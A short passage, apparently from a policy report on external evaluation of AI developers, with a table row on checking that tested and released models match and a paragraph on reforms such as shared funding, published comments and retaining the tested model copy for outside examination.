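| Matching the tested and released models | An auditor inside the company, and outsiders | Good results against cheaper substitutes, but not against a copy weakened in one skill |

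A common fund and a public threshold would need a law or an agreement among competitors. A developer could make some of the other changes alone by publishing its comments, giving up its right to approve reports, and keeping the tested copy for someone else to examine.
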